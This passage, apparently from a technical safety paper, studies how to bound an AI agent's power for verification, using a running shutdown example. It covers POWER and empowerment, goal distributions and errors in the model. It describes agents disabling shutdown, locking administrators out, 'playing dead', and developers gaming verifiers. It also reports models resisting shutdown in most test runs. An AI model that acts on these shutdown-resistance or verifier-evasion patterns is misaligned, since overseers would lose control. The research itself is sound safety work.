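The chain of inequalities suggests using empowerment to set a ceiling on the AI's power and attainment to set a floor under people's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply the inequalities to people, but the proof works for any agent that pursues goals, including an AI. A ceiling on an AI's closed-loop empowerment therefore limits how many incompatible goals it could reliably attain. With less than 0.53 bits, for example, it couldn't attain each of two such goals 90 percent of the time. A floor under human empowerment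 gives no similar guarantee about what people can attain, because the board of switches satisfies any floor up to 9 bits.

Even so, the ceiling would not distinguish the obedient agent from the wilful one, and a permanent lockout would still count as 0 bits. The ceiling could also rule out a useful assistant that has many tools and does as people ask. Estimating the empowerment of a language-model agent is a separate problem.

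A floor under human attainment would rule out the wilful agent if the goals are the four separate endings. If the goal family instead contains every non-empty set of endings, the wilful agent satisfies the eight sets that include A2, which gives the operator 3 bits, while the obedient agent gives 3.91. A floor of 3 bits would then accept an agent that ignores every instruction, so whether the floor works depends heavily on the goal family.

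The floor would also miss an AI that gathers power while still serving people well. An agent could copy itself to a thousand other machines, and the operator's attainment probabilities would not change until the agent stopped obeying instructions.

A floor that applies to every state can forbid obedience. The operator has 2 bits at S, but every ending is permanent and leaves 0 bits. A floor of 1 bit would therefore prevent the agent from following any instruction, including one to allow the shutdown. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such a constraint may be impossible to satisfy. The specification could exempt losses that people choose for themselves, but it would then have to define when a choice is really theirs.

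Finally, a floor holds only for the AI policy the verifier used in the calculation. A cautious verifier might allow for any policy the agent could follow, including one that never does what the operator asks. With that agent, the operator can't count on attaining any of the four endings. A power switch out of the agent's reach would at least guarantee D.

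## Which goals should count, and how far does the choice change the verdict?

Whether an agent satisfies a floor on the operator's power can depend on the goal family, and the agent's own POWER depends just as heavily on the goal distribution. Most of the figures so far come from drawing each state's reward independently and uniformly. Suppose instead that each goal rewards a single state with 1 per step. That state is D with probability p, and otherwise A1, A2 or A3 with equal probability. An agent at D can collect the reward only if D is the rewarded state, so D's POWER is p. An agent at H can collect it in every other case, so H's POWER is 1 − p.

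The order of the two states reverses at p = 1/2. At p = 0.3, the agent reaches the more powerful state by disabling the shutdown. At p = 0.7, it reaches the more powerful state by accepting the shutdown, so a rule against gaining power relative to inaction would let it disable the shutdown. Turner and colleagues note this sensitivity, pointing out that the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER if the only goal is to be in that state. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that an agent which regards shutdown as best would then seek power by shutting itself down.

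### Splitting one state into eight

The description of the states matters as much as the goals. Suppose the modeller notices that in A1 the agent can set the machine's status light to any of eight colours, and replaces A1 with eight states, one for each colour. H now leads to ten permanent endings. Under independent uniform rewards, the POWER of H rises from 3/4 to 10/11, and in the far-sighted limit the POWER of S rises from 4/5 to 11/12. Every state in the old model is within a ceiling of 0.85, but both S and H exceed it in the new one, although the machine itself has not changed.

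Empowerment is defined without goals, but it still depends on a choice about which outcomes to count as different. Counting eight colours as eight outcomes also raises the empowerment of H, from 1.58 bits to 3.32, and in effect assumes that the colours matter.

Extra detail can also lower POWER. If chance picks the colour, an agent that heads for A1 can expect only the average of eight rewards, which is seldom high, so the POWER of H falls to 0.71. The empowerment of H stays at 1.58 bits because the agent still has three choices with distinguishable results.

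Measures of human power have the same problem. If each colour counts as a goal, an agent that always ends in A1 but lets the operator pick the colour leaves the operator 3 bits, more than the 2 bits the fully obedient agent left before the split. Heitzig and Potham warn that a goal family can distort their measure when some goals come in many more variants than others. For tree-shaped models, they suggest making every state a goal, so that nobody has to choose the family separately. This doesn't help here, since the eight colours are already separate states.

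A designer could give all eight colours the same reward, which returns H to 3/4, or merge them into one outcome when calculating empowerment. Either way, someone has to judge that the colours don't matter.

### Putting the goal distribution to a vote

Turner and colleagues compare states across many goal distributions instead of defending a single one. They take any distribution, permute it by reassigning the rewards among the states in every possible way, and call the resulting set of distributions its orbit. They say that one state has more POWER than another for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, it has more POWER under at least as many distributions as the other does.

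The example has six states, so the orbit of the goal "reward only at D" has six versions, each rewarding a different state. H is the better choice under the three versions that reward A1, A2 or A3, and D is better under the one that rewards D. The versions that reward S or H produce ties, because an agent at D or H can never return to S or H.

H also wins if we start from the distribution with p = 0.7, which favours D. Of the 60 ways to reassign its probabilities among the six states, 44 favour H, 10 favour D and 6 are ties. In the special case of independent uniform rewards, permuting the states leaves the distribution unchanged, so the orbit has a single member.

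The *more-options result* gives a condition under which a state never loses such a vote. If swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every undominated visit distribution at state A into one available at state B, then B has at least as much POWER as A for most goal distributions, at every discount rate. If B also has an undominated visit distribution left over, it wins the vote outright in some orbits. A similar result covers actions. If the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second for most goal distributions, provided that the agent can't reach the states involved another way.

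This condition is hard to meet, and the shutdown example fails it. An agent at D spends all its time in D, while an agent at H spends one step at H before it settles, and no relabelling removes that step. If accepting the shutdown also took an extra step, through a countdown state, then swapping the countdown state with H and D with A1 would give the required match.

### Why shutdown tends to lose

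The timing of such steps no longer matters for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward. For a given reward function, that average depends only on the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. Turner and colleagues call this breakdown of time a recurrent state distribution, and their main theorem compares sets of these distributions.

Suppose that exchanging pairs of labels turns every pattern in a small set into one in a larger set, and that no state in either set appears in any other undominated pattern. Then, for most goal distributions, optimal policies are at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. In the example, the small set contains only "stay in D forever" and the larger set contains the permanent stays in A1, A2 and A3. Exchanging D with A1 meets the first condition because it turns "stay in D forever" into "stay in A1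 forever".

It follows that staying forever in any one state tends to be optimal for fewer goals than the alternatives combined. This tends to apply to shutdown because modellers usually represent it as a single state that the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where dying leads to one "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of long-run patterns open. The theorem doesn't imply that agents avoid passing through a particular state, so a robot may still stop in the middle of a room and then move on.

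These results compare options but don't provide a number that a safety specification could cap. H beats D by 3 votes to 1 or by 44 to 10, but an engineer can't tell from either score whether H gives the agent too much power. The guarantee is also weak, because it requires only that at least half of each orbit agrees or ties. Turner and colleagues leave open whether an environment with a million suitable relabellings creates a stronger incentive than an environment with one.

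An action that leads to more POWER isn't always optimal for more goals, either. In one of their examples, an agent can go to a junction with a POWER of 3/4 or one with 2/3. Under independent uniform rewards, going to the less powerful junction is optimal with probability 2/3, because the other is a detour for most goals.

The word "most" also gives every permutation equal weight. "Reward at D" counts as much as "reward at A1", even if the developers spent a year training the agent to accept shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they argue that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

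### Dreamland

Thorstad challenges the counting argument by applying it to a different case. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state could be something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it.

In the running example, if ten Dreamland states replaced D, an agent there would have a POWER of 10/11, compared with 3/4 at H, so disabling the shutdown would look like giving up power.

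Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then engineers have an easy fix for the threat. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but it implies that the number of states is no longer a good guide to what agents will do. The argument that most agents would avoid shutdown relied entirely on that number, since it counted shutdown as one state among many.

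The dilemma is worse for a verifier than for a forecaster, because a developer whose agent failed a limit on POWER relative to inaction could get it to pass by describing the shutdown in more detail.

Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about an agent's behaviour by permuting its goals, because the agent pursues the goals it actually has. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. Likewise, the theorems are relevant to real systems only if training could easily have produced the permuted goals, and this cannot be checked in the model, which includes no training process.

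That seems a strong objection to weighting goals equally when forecasting what an agent will do. It matters less when setting a limit on what an agent could do, because an engineer can want such a limit without believing that every goal is equally likely. But the engineer then needs another reason to weight the goals equally.

### Random goals without a bias towards resources

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts from random goals but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He assumes that every possible world has the same average value to the agent, that the values are symmetric around that average, and that the value of one world gives no information about the value of another. He proves that, under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two one-off acts.

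This is compatible with the result about shutdown. In the example, the complete plan "disable the shutdown and pick 1" is as likely to beat doing nothing as to lose to it. Disabling has an advantage because three such plans begin with it. With independent uniform rewards, a perfectly far-sighted agent at S disables the shutdown with probability 3/4.

Gallow likewise finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, as well as biases towards leaving less to chance and keeping one's current desires. He finds no bias towards survival or acquiring resources as such, and he argues that wanting more choices later differs from wanting power in any ordinary sense.

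Gallow also shows that what can be proved depends on how outcomes are described. Suppose an agent can bring about any ending with certainty or press a button that picks one at random. If its goals concern only the endings, no goal makes the button strictly better than every other choice. If the outcomes also record how the agent reached them, some goals do, because the agent might prefer not to know what is coming. He thinks real decisions need the more detailed description, because agents can care about what they do as well as where they end up.

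### Situations that power cannot rank

Tarsney defends more of the original idea. He draws the agents' goals at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, gives some probability to every range of values, and almost never makes all outcomes equally good. He compares situations by the lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that the agent could bring about in each.

A random agent is more likely to choose one situation over another if it offers all the other's lotteries and more, as S does compared with H. If the larger situation extends the smaller one's lotteries in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses it and may even accept some risk to reach it. D and H offer different endings, so the comparison works only after relabelling D as A1. In such cases, Tarsney's general result is the weaker one that a random agent is at least as likely to choose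 the larger set.

But many pairs of situations fit none of these comparisons, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could settle them. His proof uses two situations, illustrated here with four permanent endings. In the first, the agent can veto one ending, and chance picks among the other three. In the second, it can raise one ending's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent for which only one ending is bad prefers the first situation, while an agent for which only one ending is good prefers the second.

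Calculating POWER for both situations gives:

| Goals in the average | POWER with the veto | POWER with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| One ending worth 0, the rest 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Independent uniform rewards | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One ending worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Each of these goal distributions treats the four endings alike, so impartiality between outcomes doesn't determine which situation gives more power. Tarsney's theorem applies to any measure that assigns a single number to every situation. However such a measure ranks the veto and the boost, it is a poor guide to what agents would choose under some impartial distribution of goals. Empowerment, for example, is 0.42 bits with the veto and 0.21 with the boost, so it ranks the veto higher even when almost all agents would choose the boost.

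The problem shrinks as an agent approaches what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No such agent would prefer another situation, whatever its goals. He concludes that the argument for power-seeking is more predictive for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power than for agents in a world of many competitors. Whether an agent has absolute power still depends on which outcomes the model lists. In the running example, an agent at S already has it, because the model lists only four endings and the agent can reach them all.

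### Choosing goals for a verifier

A verifier therefore needs a defensible goal distribution. Suppose again that A1 is the ending in which the agent has locked the administrators out. The table compares several goal distributions, and its last column shows what happens when the modeller splits A1 by colour.

| Goals in the average | D | A1 | H | H after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform rewards | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
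| Reward at D with probability 0.7, otherwise at one of A1–A3 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Lockout only: reward in every version of A1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest POWER under any goal with rewards from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Uniform rewards need no list of goals and give simple formulas. But they still don't distinguish a lockout from a shutdown, and the result for H depends on how detailed the description of the light is.

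Measuring POWER over a list of dangerous goals separates the lockout from the shutdown. Splitting A1 changes nothing, provided that the goal covers all eight versions. As with a list of forbidden effects, someone has to think of each danger in advance. A ceiling on POWER still can't separate H from the starting state S for a far-sighted agent, because under the lockout goal S has a POWER of γ, which is close to H's value of 1. A limit on the change in POWER relative to inaction does better, because it compares 1 at H with 0 at D.

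Averaging over a list of dangers can hide the worst of them. If a designer adds nine goals that the agent can't advance from H, the average there falls from 1 to 0.1, even though the agent can lock people out as easily as before. The verifier should therefore test each goal separately and use the highest result.

This is a worst case over a family of goals, and its usefulness depends on the size of the family. If the family contains every goal, it includes one that rewards all states equally, and every state gets the maximum POWER. A narrower family might let p range from 0.2 to 0.6 in the opening example. The gain from disabling the shutdown rather than doing nothing is 1 − 2p, so it ranges from −0.2 to 0.6. A change limit of 0.5 would forbid the action, although the gain is below 0.5 for many distributions in the family.

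The verifier only has to check the two ends of the range of p. POWER is an average over goals, so a mixture of goal distributions can't have a higher POWER than the highest among them, and the same holds for a difference in POWER between two states. Using every permutation as the family would avoid favouring any state, but the number of permutations grows from 720 for six states to more than a trillion for fifteen. This family can also be too strict to be useful, because if it starts from "reward only at D", some permutation gives D the maximum POWER and another gives it to H.

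For a safety case, the most defensible of these choices seems to be a worst case over a short list of named dangers, each defined broadly enough that adding detail to the model can't change the result. Uniform rewards could still help flag a sudden growth in options that nobody thought to list, as long as the verifier describes the states the same way throughout.

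## Does a bound survive errors in the model of the environment?

POWER, attainable utility and empowerment all depend on the transition probabilities in the dynamics model, even when the list of dangerous goals is well chosen. A proof that H's POWER is at most 3/4 therefore applies only to the six-state transition table, which may not match the real machine.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the modeller has listed every state and action correctly but has some probabilities slightly wrong. For each state and action, the total variation distance is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. Let d be the largest of these distances. If an action leads to D 99.5 percent of the time but always leads to D in the model, the distance for that action is 0.005.

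The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds the effect on value. With rewards between 0 and 1, one step misplaces at most d of the probability, and misplaced probability changes later value by at most 1/(1 − γ) per unit. The mistake can recur at every later step, which contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ):

|true value − modelled value| ≤ γd/(1 − γ)²

This holds for every policy, so it also holds for the optimal value. POWER subtracts the current state's reward, which is the same in both models, and multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ. Averaging over goals can't enlarge the error, so:

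error in POWER ≤ d/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 and d = 0.005 the bound is 0.5, the whole range that POWER can take under independent uniform rewards.

This bound can be tightened. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof adds a new error of d at every step, even after the errors sum to more than the total probability of 1. They instead track how much probability the two models still agree on, which is at least (1 − d)ᵗ after t steps. For POWER, their result gives a bound of d/(1 − γ + γd).

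| γ | Standard bound at d = 0.005 | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.999 | 5.00 | 0.83 |
| approaching 1 | no limit | 1.00 |

Lobel and Parr prove that their bound on value can't be improved without knowing more than the size of the model's errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from how the model is learned, since tighter analysis won't help.

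Suppose a shut-down machine in the running example actually has a 0.5 percent chance per step of restarting at H. With γ at 0.99 and independent uniform rewards, D's POWER is 0.58 instead of 0.50. If the only goal is to lock the administrators out, D's POWER is 0.33 instead of 0, which is close to the largest error the bound allows. Averaging over many goals reduces the error because most of them gain little from a restart. A test against one named danger is otherwise more defensible, but it lacks this averaging. As γ approaches 1, D's POWER approaches H's under both sets of goals, because a restart is certain to happen eventually.

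Errors in the model also affect attainable utility and empowerment. At the same γ and d, an attainable utility can be wrong by up to 33 out of a maximum of 100, and each term of the AUP penalty compares two attainable utilities. By a standard entropy inequality, five-step empowerment in a model with six states can be wrong by about 0.45 bits.

For an action with two possible outcomes, the usual sampling bound (Hoeffding's inequality) calls for about 74,000 trials of that action in that state to bring the model's error down to 0.005 with 95 percent confidence. Bringing the error in POWER down to 0.05 at γ = 0.99 would take more than six million trials. Because d is a worst case over all states and actions, it can be large even when the model predicts nearly every logged step correctly, since the model may be completely wrong about a command that nobody ran. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu,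 2026), a survey of 163 works, also warns against inferring the safety of a learned model from its predictive accuracy alone.

### An option that nobody modelled

Now suppose the probabilities are exact but H has 97 further outcomes that the modeller never listed, all permanent and one step away. Its POWER under independent uniform rewards is then 100/101, or about 0.99, instead of 3/4, and its empowerment is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, instead of 1.58. The AUP penalty with the four auxiliary rewards doesn't change, even if one of the 97 outcomes is a disaster, because reaching A1 is worth the same as before.

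The simulation lemma doesn't help when the model is missing an action, because it compares models that have the same states and actions. The modeller could add the missing action as a button that does nothing, but d for that button may then be 1, in which case the bound on the error in POWER is also 1.

If a model leaves out actions, any resulting error is in the dangerous direction for a ceiling. An extra action can't lower the optimal value of any goal or the channel capacity, so a model with missing actions either understates the agent's power or gets it right. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to overestimate the relevant effects where that is feasible. At the extreme, a modeller could use the upper limit on POWER for six states, which is 6/7. That bound would hold however the agent really moves among those states, but it would be the same in every state and would still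 leave out the other 97.

Testers might be able to find the missing options first. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies a decision maker who knows only some of her actions and can spend a turn exploring for more. She might, for example, be playing a video game that responds to eye movements while thinking that only the arrow keys matter. What she can learn depends on how the chance of discovery changes as she searches. Suppose one action is missing, and the chance of finding it on try t, after earlier failures, is 1/(t + 1). The chance that it is still hidden after 99 tries is 1 percent, and more searching lowers it further. If the chance on try t is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the probability that the action stays hidden remains above one half, however long she searches.

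Halpern and colleagues show that when a decision maker is too unlikely to discover new actions, no algorithm can reliably learn to act near-optimally, even if she knows how many actions there are. They treat the probability of discovery as her own estimate. A team that searches for hidden options and finds none must also rely on its own estimate of how likely it was to find them, and a capable agent may search better than the team did.

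### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

A cautious modeller can give each probability a range. This produces an interval MDP, a simple kind of robust MDP that represents every model whose probabilities fit the ranges. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains how to adapt the usual calculation of optimal value. To get an upper bound, the calculation gives every next state its minimum probability, then assigns the leftover probability to the most valuable states first, up to each one's maximum. For a lower bound, it starts with the least valuable. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that repeating these steps converges to bounds that hold for every model in the set. Setting a maximum for an AI's POWER requires the upper bound, and guaranteeing a minimum for a person's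 power requires the lower one.

The interval calculation can give a loose bound. Suppose a state has a single action, which leads to D with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise to A1. Under independent uniform rewards, the state's POWER is exactly 1/2 in every one of these models. The interval calculation gives an upper bound of 0.53, because it picks the most favourable probability separately for each goal. The bound can also be loose when the unknown probabilities depend on each other. If two off switches share a power supply, giving each switch its own range of failure probabilities allows combinations that can't happen.

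In return, the bound still holds if the probabilities change from one step to the next, provided that they stay within their ranges, but it can fail if the models leave out options. All the models in the set share the same states and actions, and the standard methods also require that a transition missing from one model be missing from all of them. H has three endings in every model, so its upper bound is 3/4, far below the true value of 0.99.

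The modeller could add a state called "elsewhere" that fully satisfies every goal, and let any action lead there with a probability of up to 0.005. At γ = 0.99, the upper bound on POWER becomes 0.83 for H and 0.67 for D. These bounds cover rare accidents but not a hidden command that works every time, because the agent can choose to use it. Covering such a command would require a probability of 1, which would raise the upper bound to 1.

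### When accepting shutdown is stable

A verifier might instead ask whether an agent's good behaviour survives a change of environment. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) consider only one form of power-seeking, resisting shutdown. The designer picks a set of safe states that the agent can't leave, such as being switched off. An environment is (N, ε)-safe if every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average, wherever it starts. The shutdown example fails this test for any goal, because an agent in A1 can never reach D.

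Their distance between environments rests on bisimulation, the idea that two states are alike if the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to similar states:

distance(s, s′) = max over actions of [ c_R × difference in reward + c_T × W(next states) ]

Here W is the least work needed to turn one set of next-state probabilities into the other, where moving probability between two states takes work equal to the amount moved times the distance between them. The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. Two environments are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other. They must have the same actions but need not have the same number of states, so splitting A1 into eight coloured versions with equal rewards, one of which is picked at random, adds no distance.

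Gunter and colleagues prove that if an environment is (N, ε)-safe, there is some δ such that every environment within δ of it is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that its safe states are more than √δ from all other states. The theorem doesn't give a practical value for δ, which they warn may be extremely small.

The proviso excludes what they call *playing dead*. They take a safe environment and add an imitation of the shutdown state, from which the agent can escape with a tiny probability at each step. Every route that led to shutdown now leads to the imitation instead. With an escape probability of one in a million and γ at 0.99, the imitation is within 0.0001 of real shutdown, yet no near-optimal policy shuts down permanently. To rule this out, a verifier has to know which states of the new environment resemble shutdown, and it may not know about a restart that its model omits.

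The definition of safety is also weak, because an agent can resist shutdown for a while and still meet it if it shuts down later. Gunter and colleagues note that adding a 1 in N chance of shutdown to every step makes any environment meet the definition. If N is 1,000, an agent could act without restriction for 1,000 steps on average.

Their second theorem is for a fixed policy, such as a language model. The states are the model's internal representations of its input, together with facts about the world that it can't see, and the actions are the tokens it can produce. Safety is now the probability of eventually reaching a safe state. The distance between two environments combines the change in transition probabilities with the movement of the representations, multiplied by how sharply the model's output can respond. For small enough changes, safety falls by less than the distance multiplied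 by

1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × number of safe states

where λ describes how slowly the agent reaches a safe state. If it has a 1 percent chance of shutting down at each step, λ is 0.99, and with one safe state the multiplier is 10,100. A distance of 0.00001 could then cost 10 percentage points of safety. The distance itself includes a factor for the number of states, which for a language model is enormous.

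Real models' sensitivity to small changes in wording suggests that this pessimism has some basis. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Instructing the models to comply cut this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A safety result measured with that instruction in the prompt would be weak evidence about the same model without it. Gunter and colleagues add that more capable models may represent test inputs and real ones more differently, which would make the two environments less alike, although developers can at least measure this difference.

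For large changes in the environment, one theorem suggests that a bound may not survive. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers an agent in a situation from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. The paper assumes that the agent has learned a goal at random from those that fit its training. If the agent could reach and keep returning to n other states, and it is far-sighted enough, at least n goals favour avoiding shutdown for every one that favours accepting it. Thorstad objects that training does carry over to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. But a verifier needs a limit on how badly training could fail to carry over, and the snake example doesn't provide one.

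### Hidden information and people who react

All the calculations so far assume that the agent can see which state it is in. If it can't, its real POWER may be lower. An agent at H that doesn't know which button leads to which ending can do no better than guess, so its POWER is 1/2. The assumption is therefore safe for an upper bound on the AI's power but unsafe for a lower bound on people's power. An operator who faces the same unlabelled buttons gets the intended ending a third of the time, but a calculation that makes this assumption would give 100 percent.

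The standard repair is to replace each state with a belief, which assigns a probability to every state the agent might be in. An agent that is unsure of the rules themselves can hold beliefs over several complete models. Gunter and colleagues describe both steps and acknowledge that the number of states may grow explosively. The true environment must also be among the candidate models, so the repair doesn't help when all of them omit an option that the agent really has.

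People cause a further difficulty because their behaviour is part of the transition probabilities and depends on what the AI is like. With the obedient agent and ζ = 2, an operator who attains each ending 90 percent of the time has 1.70 bits of capability-based power. If months of reliable service make the operator careless and the success rate drops to 70 percent, the operator's power falls to 0.97 bits, below a floor of 1 bit, although the agent's policy is the same. A proof that the agent's POWER is low can also change operators' behaviour, for example by leading them to connect the agent to a second machine that the proof did not cover.

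Ranges can account for some of this if they are wide enough to cover both careless and careful operators. The order of events also matters. In one example from Suilen and colleagues, the guaranteed reward is 75 if the worst-case probabilities can't depend on the decision maker's latest action, and 55 if they can. A lower bound for a person whose AI observes their action before responding should assume that the probabilities can depend on that action.

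*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents keep refining a model that a verifier can analyse, and correct departures from the specification as they appear. This would help if an operator slowly grew careless, since the success rate recorded in the logs would fall. It would not help with an unlisted command that leads straight to A1, because the first evidence of the error would be that the administrators could no longer log in.

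## Can a bound be computed and certified when the model is known?

Even when the dynamics model is exact and complete, the verifier has to turn it into a bound on power that a second party can check. This is routine when the model is a table small enough to write down. It takes a lot of computation when the model describes many parts at once, and it is impossible in general when the state is hidden or the model is an arbitrary program.

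### One number per state

For a single reward function, a certificate can be a list that gives every state s a number U(s). The list must satisfy the *Bellman inequality* for every state and every action:

U(s) ≥ R(s) + γ × E[ U(s′) ], where s′ is the next state

If it does, U(s) is at least the optimal value V\*(s). Applying the inequality at each step of any policy from s shows that, after n steps, U(s) is at least the expected discounted reward so far plus γⁿ times an average of numbers from the list. The last term goes to zero as n grows, so no policy's value at s can exceed U(s).

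Suppose the goal is to lock the administrators out, with a reward of 1 per step in A1 and γ at 0.9. A list with 8.1 at S, 9 at H, 10 at A1 and 0 elsewhere satisfies all nine inequalities. A looser list with 9 at S and 9.5 at H also satisfies them, but proves a weaker bound. A list with 8 at S fails because disabling the shutdown leads to H, so the value at S must be at least 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. The checker uses only the list and the model, so the numbers can come from a careful planner or an untrusted neural network.

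*Bounding Procedures for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2011) notes that the optimal values are the smallest list that satisfies the inequalities, so a linear program can find them. If a list violates some inequalities, but none by more than e, adding e/(1 − γ) to every number makes them all hold. At γ = 0.99, correcting a shortfall of 0.0001 raises each number by only 0.01.

Rescaling the bound of 8.1 at S shows that POWER for the lockout goal is at most 0.9. Bounding the worst case over a short list of named dangers therefore requires only one certificate per danger.

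Certifying a limit on change also requires lower bounds, because the baseline could be lower than estimated. The value of any policy is a lower bound on the optimal value. For the AUP penalty, the verifier needs an upper and a lower bound on two values for each auxiliary reward. If the bounds leave each value uncertain by 0.1, the penalty of 33.3 for disabling the shutdown could come out as high as 34.1.

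Lower bounds on a person's chance of reaching a goal need more care if there is no discount. Suppose the system can stay forever in a state where it tells the operator that the request is in progress. A claimed success probability of 1 in that state is self-consistent, because the next state is the same one, yet the request is never fulfilled. The certificate must therefore also prove progress toward the goal. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) covers certificates for such probabilities.

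The checker can contain mistakes as well. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the standard algorithms for computing optimal values, and corrected an error in a textbook proof for one of them. The paper also describes an alternative in which unverified software does the calculation and a verified checker validates its certificate. That design seems better here because the checker is short and the search for a good bound can use whatever software is fastest.

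### Averaging over goals

POWER under a broad goal distribution requires the optimal value for infinitely many reward functions. Turner and colleagues remark that finding an optimal policy is hard enough for one. But a verifier can draw n reward functions at random, calculate the rescaled optimal value for each, and take the average. With rewards between 0 and 1, every one of these values lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies:

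chance that the average is wrong by more than t ≤ 2 × e^(−2nt²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with a failure probability of one in a million, n has to be about 72,500. This number doesn't depend on the size of the model or on γ, although each calculation takes longer in a larger model. Solving an MDP gives the values of all its states at once, so the verifier can reuse the same samples for every state if it divides the allowed failure probability among the states.

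| Allowed error in POWER | Solved MDPs for one state | Solved MDPs for a million states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,900 | 5,700 |
| 0.01 | 72,500 | 141,600 |
| 0.001 | 7.3 million | 14.2 million |

An error of 0.01 is too large to distinguish 99 permanent endings from 999, because their POWER differs by only 0.009. Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than necessary in such cases, because it allows for values spread across the whole range, whereas with 99 endings the best reward is nearly always close to 1. If the verifier can establish how little the values vary, Bernstein's inequality reduces the number of samples required for one state in the last row from 7.3 million to about 12,500.

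Each sampled goal can come with its own Bellman certificate, which proves an upper bound for that goal. The average of these bounds, plus the margin t, is an upper bound on POWER except with the stated probability. The checker should pick the random seed, and only after the developer has fixed the model. A developer who could try a million seeds and submit the most favorable one would make a one-in-a-million failure plausible.

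Exact calculation would remove the failure probability, but it is probably infeasible for some models. The argument comes from project planning, where a project takes as long as its longest chain of dependent tasks. Hagstrom proved in 1988 that calculating the expected time is #P-hard when task durations are random, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle. Finding the best route through a model without loops is the same kind of problem, with rewards in place of durations.

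A small example shows why POWER can be hard to compute exactly. Suppose every route to the end has L states, and a coin toss decides whether each state is worth 0 or 1, scaled up to cancel the discount. Add a bypass that is always worth L − 1. The best total is then L if some route has a 1 in every state, and L − 1 otherwise. The average best total therefore exceeds L − 1 by exactly the probability that such a route exists, and computing that probability is a standard #P-hard problem in network reliability. Extending this result to POWER is an inference that Turner and colleagues don't draw. The example also uses a goal distribution that treats states differently, so it leaves open whether POWER is easier to compute with independent uniform rewards. Sampling avoids the difficulty because the best route for any one draw of rewards is quick to find.

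### What the existing tools have handled

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER in this way, solving gridworlds for reward functions drawn uniformly at random. The single-agent worlds were a three-by-three grid, a seven-by-seven maze and an irregular grid of 220 cells. In 2022 Gladstone AI released the software as an open-source tool called POWERplay. It estimates POWER, and adding the Hoeffding margin to an estimate would turn it into a bound.

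A second agent makes the models much larger. The maze has 31 open cells, so two agents can occupy it in 31 × 31 = 961 ways, and a third would raise that to 29,791. Harris simulated a human and an AI that learned its behaviour in response to the human, with neither able to enter the other's cell. A far-sighted AI had its highest POWER when the human stood in a dead end that the AI could block. This pattern appeared rather suddenly as Harris raised the discount rate γ, so a verifier that checked only a lower γ could have missed it.

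POWER increases with the planning horizon whenever the agent can stay put in any state, as a lone agent can in these gridworlds. Harris says that it always increases, but this is not true in general. The robot that has to return to its dock after every visit to a shelf has a POWER of nearly 2/3 when γ is close to 0 and about 7/12 when γ is close to 1. It would meet a ceiling of 0.6 at γ = 0.99 but exceed it at γ = 0.1, so a verifier cannot, in general, check a single γ close to 1 and apply the result to every smaller one.

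### A certificate for empowerment

Empowerment is a maximum over action probabilities, and any particular choice of probabilities gives only a lower bound. An upper bound comes from the outcomes instead. Pick any reference distribution q over them. For each action, measure how far its outcomes diverge from q:

divergence(a) = Σ p(outcome | a) × log₂[ p(outcome | a) / q(outcome) ]

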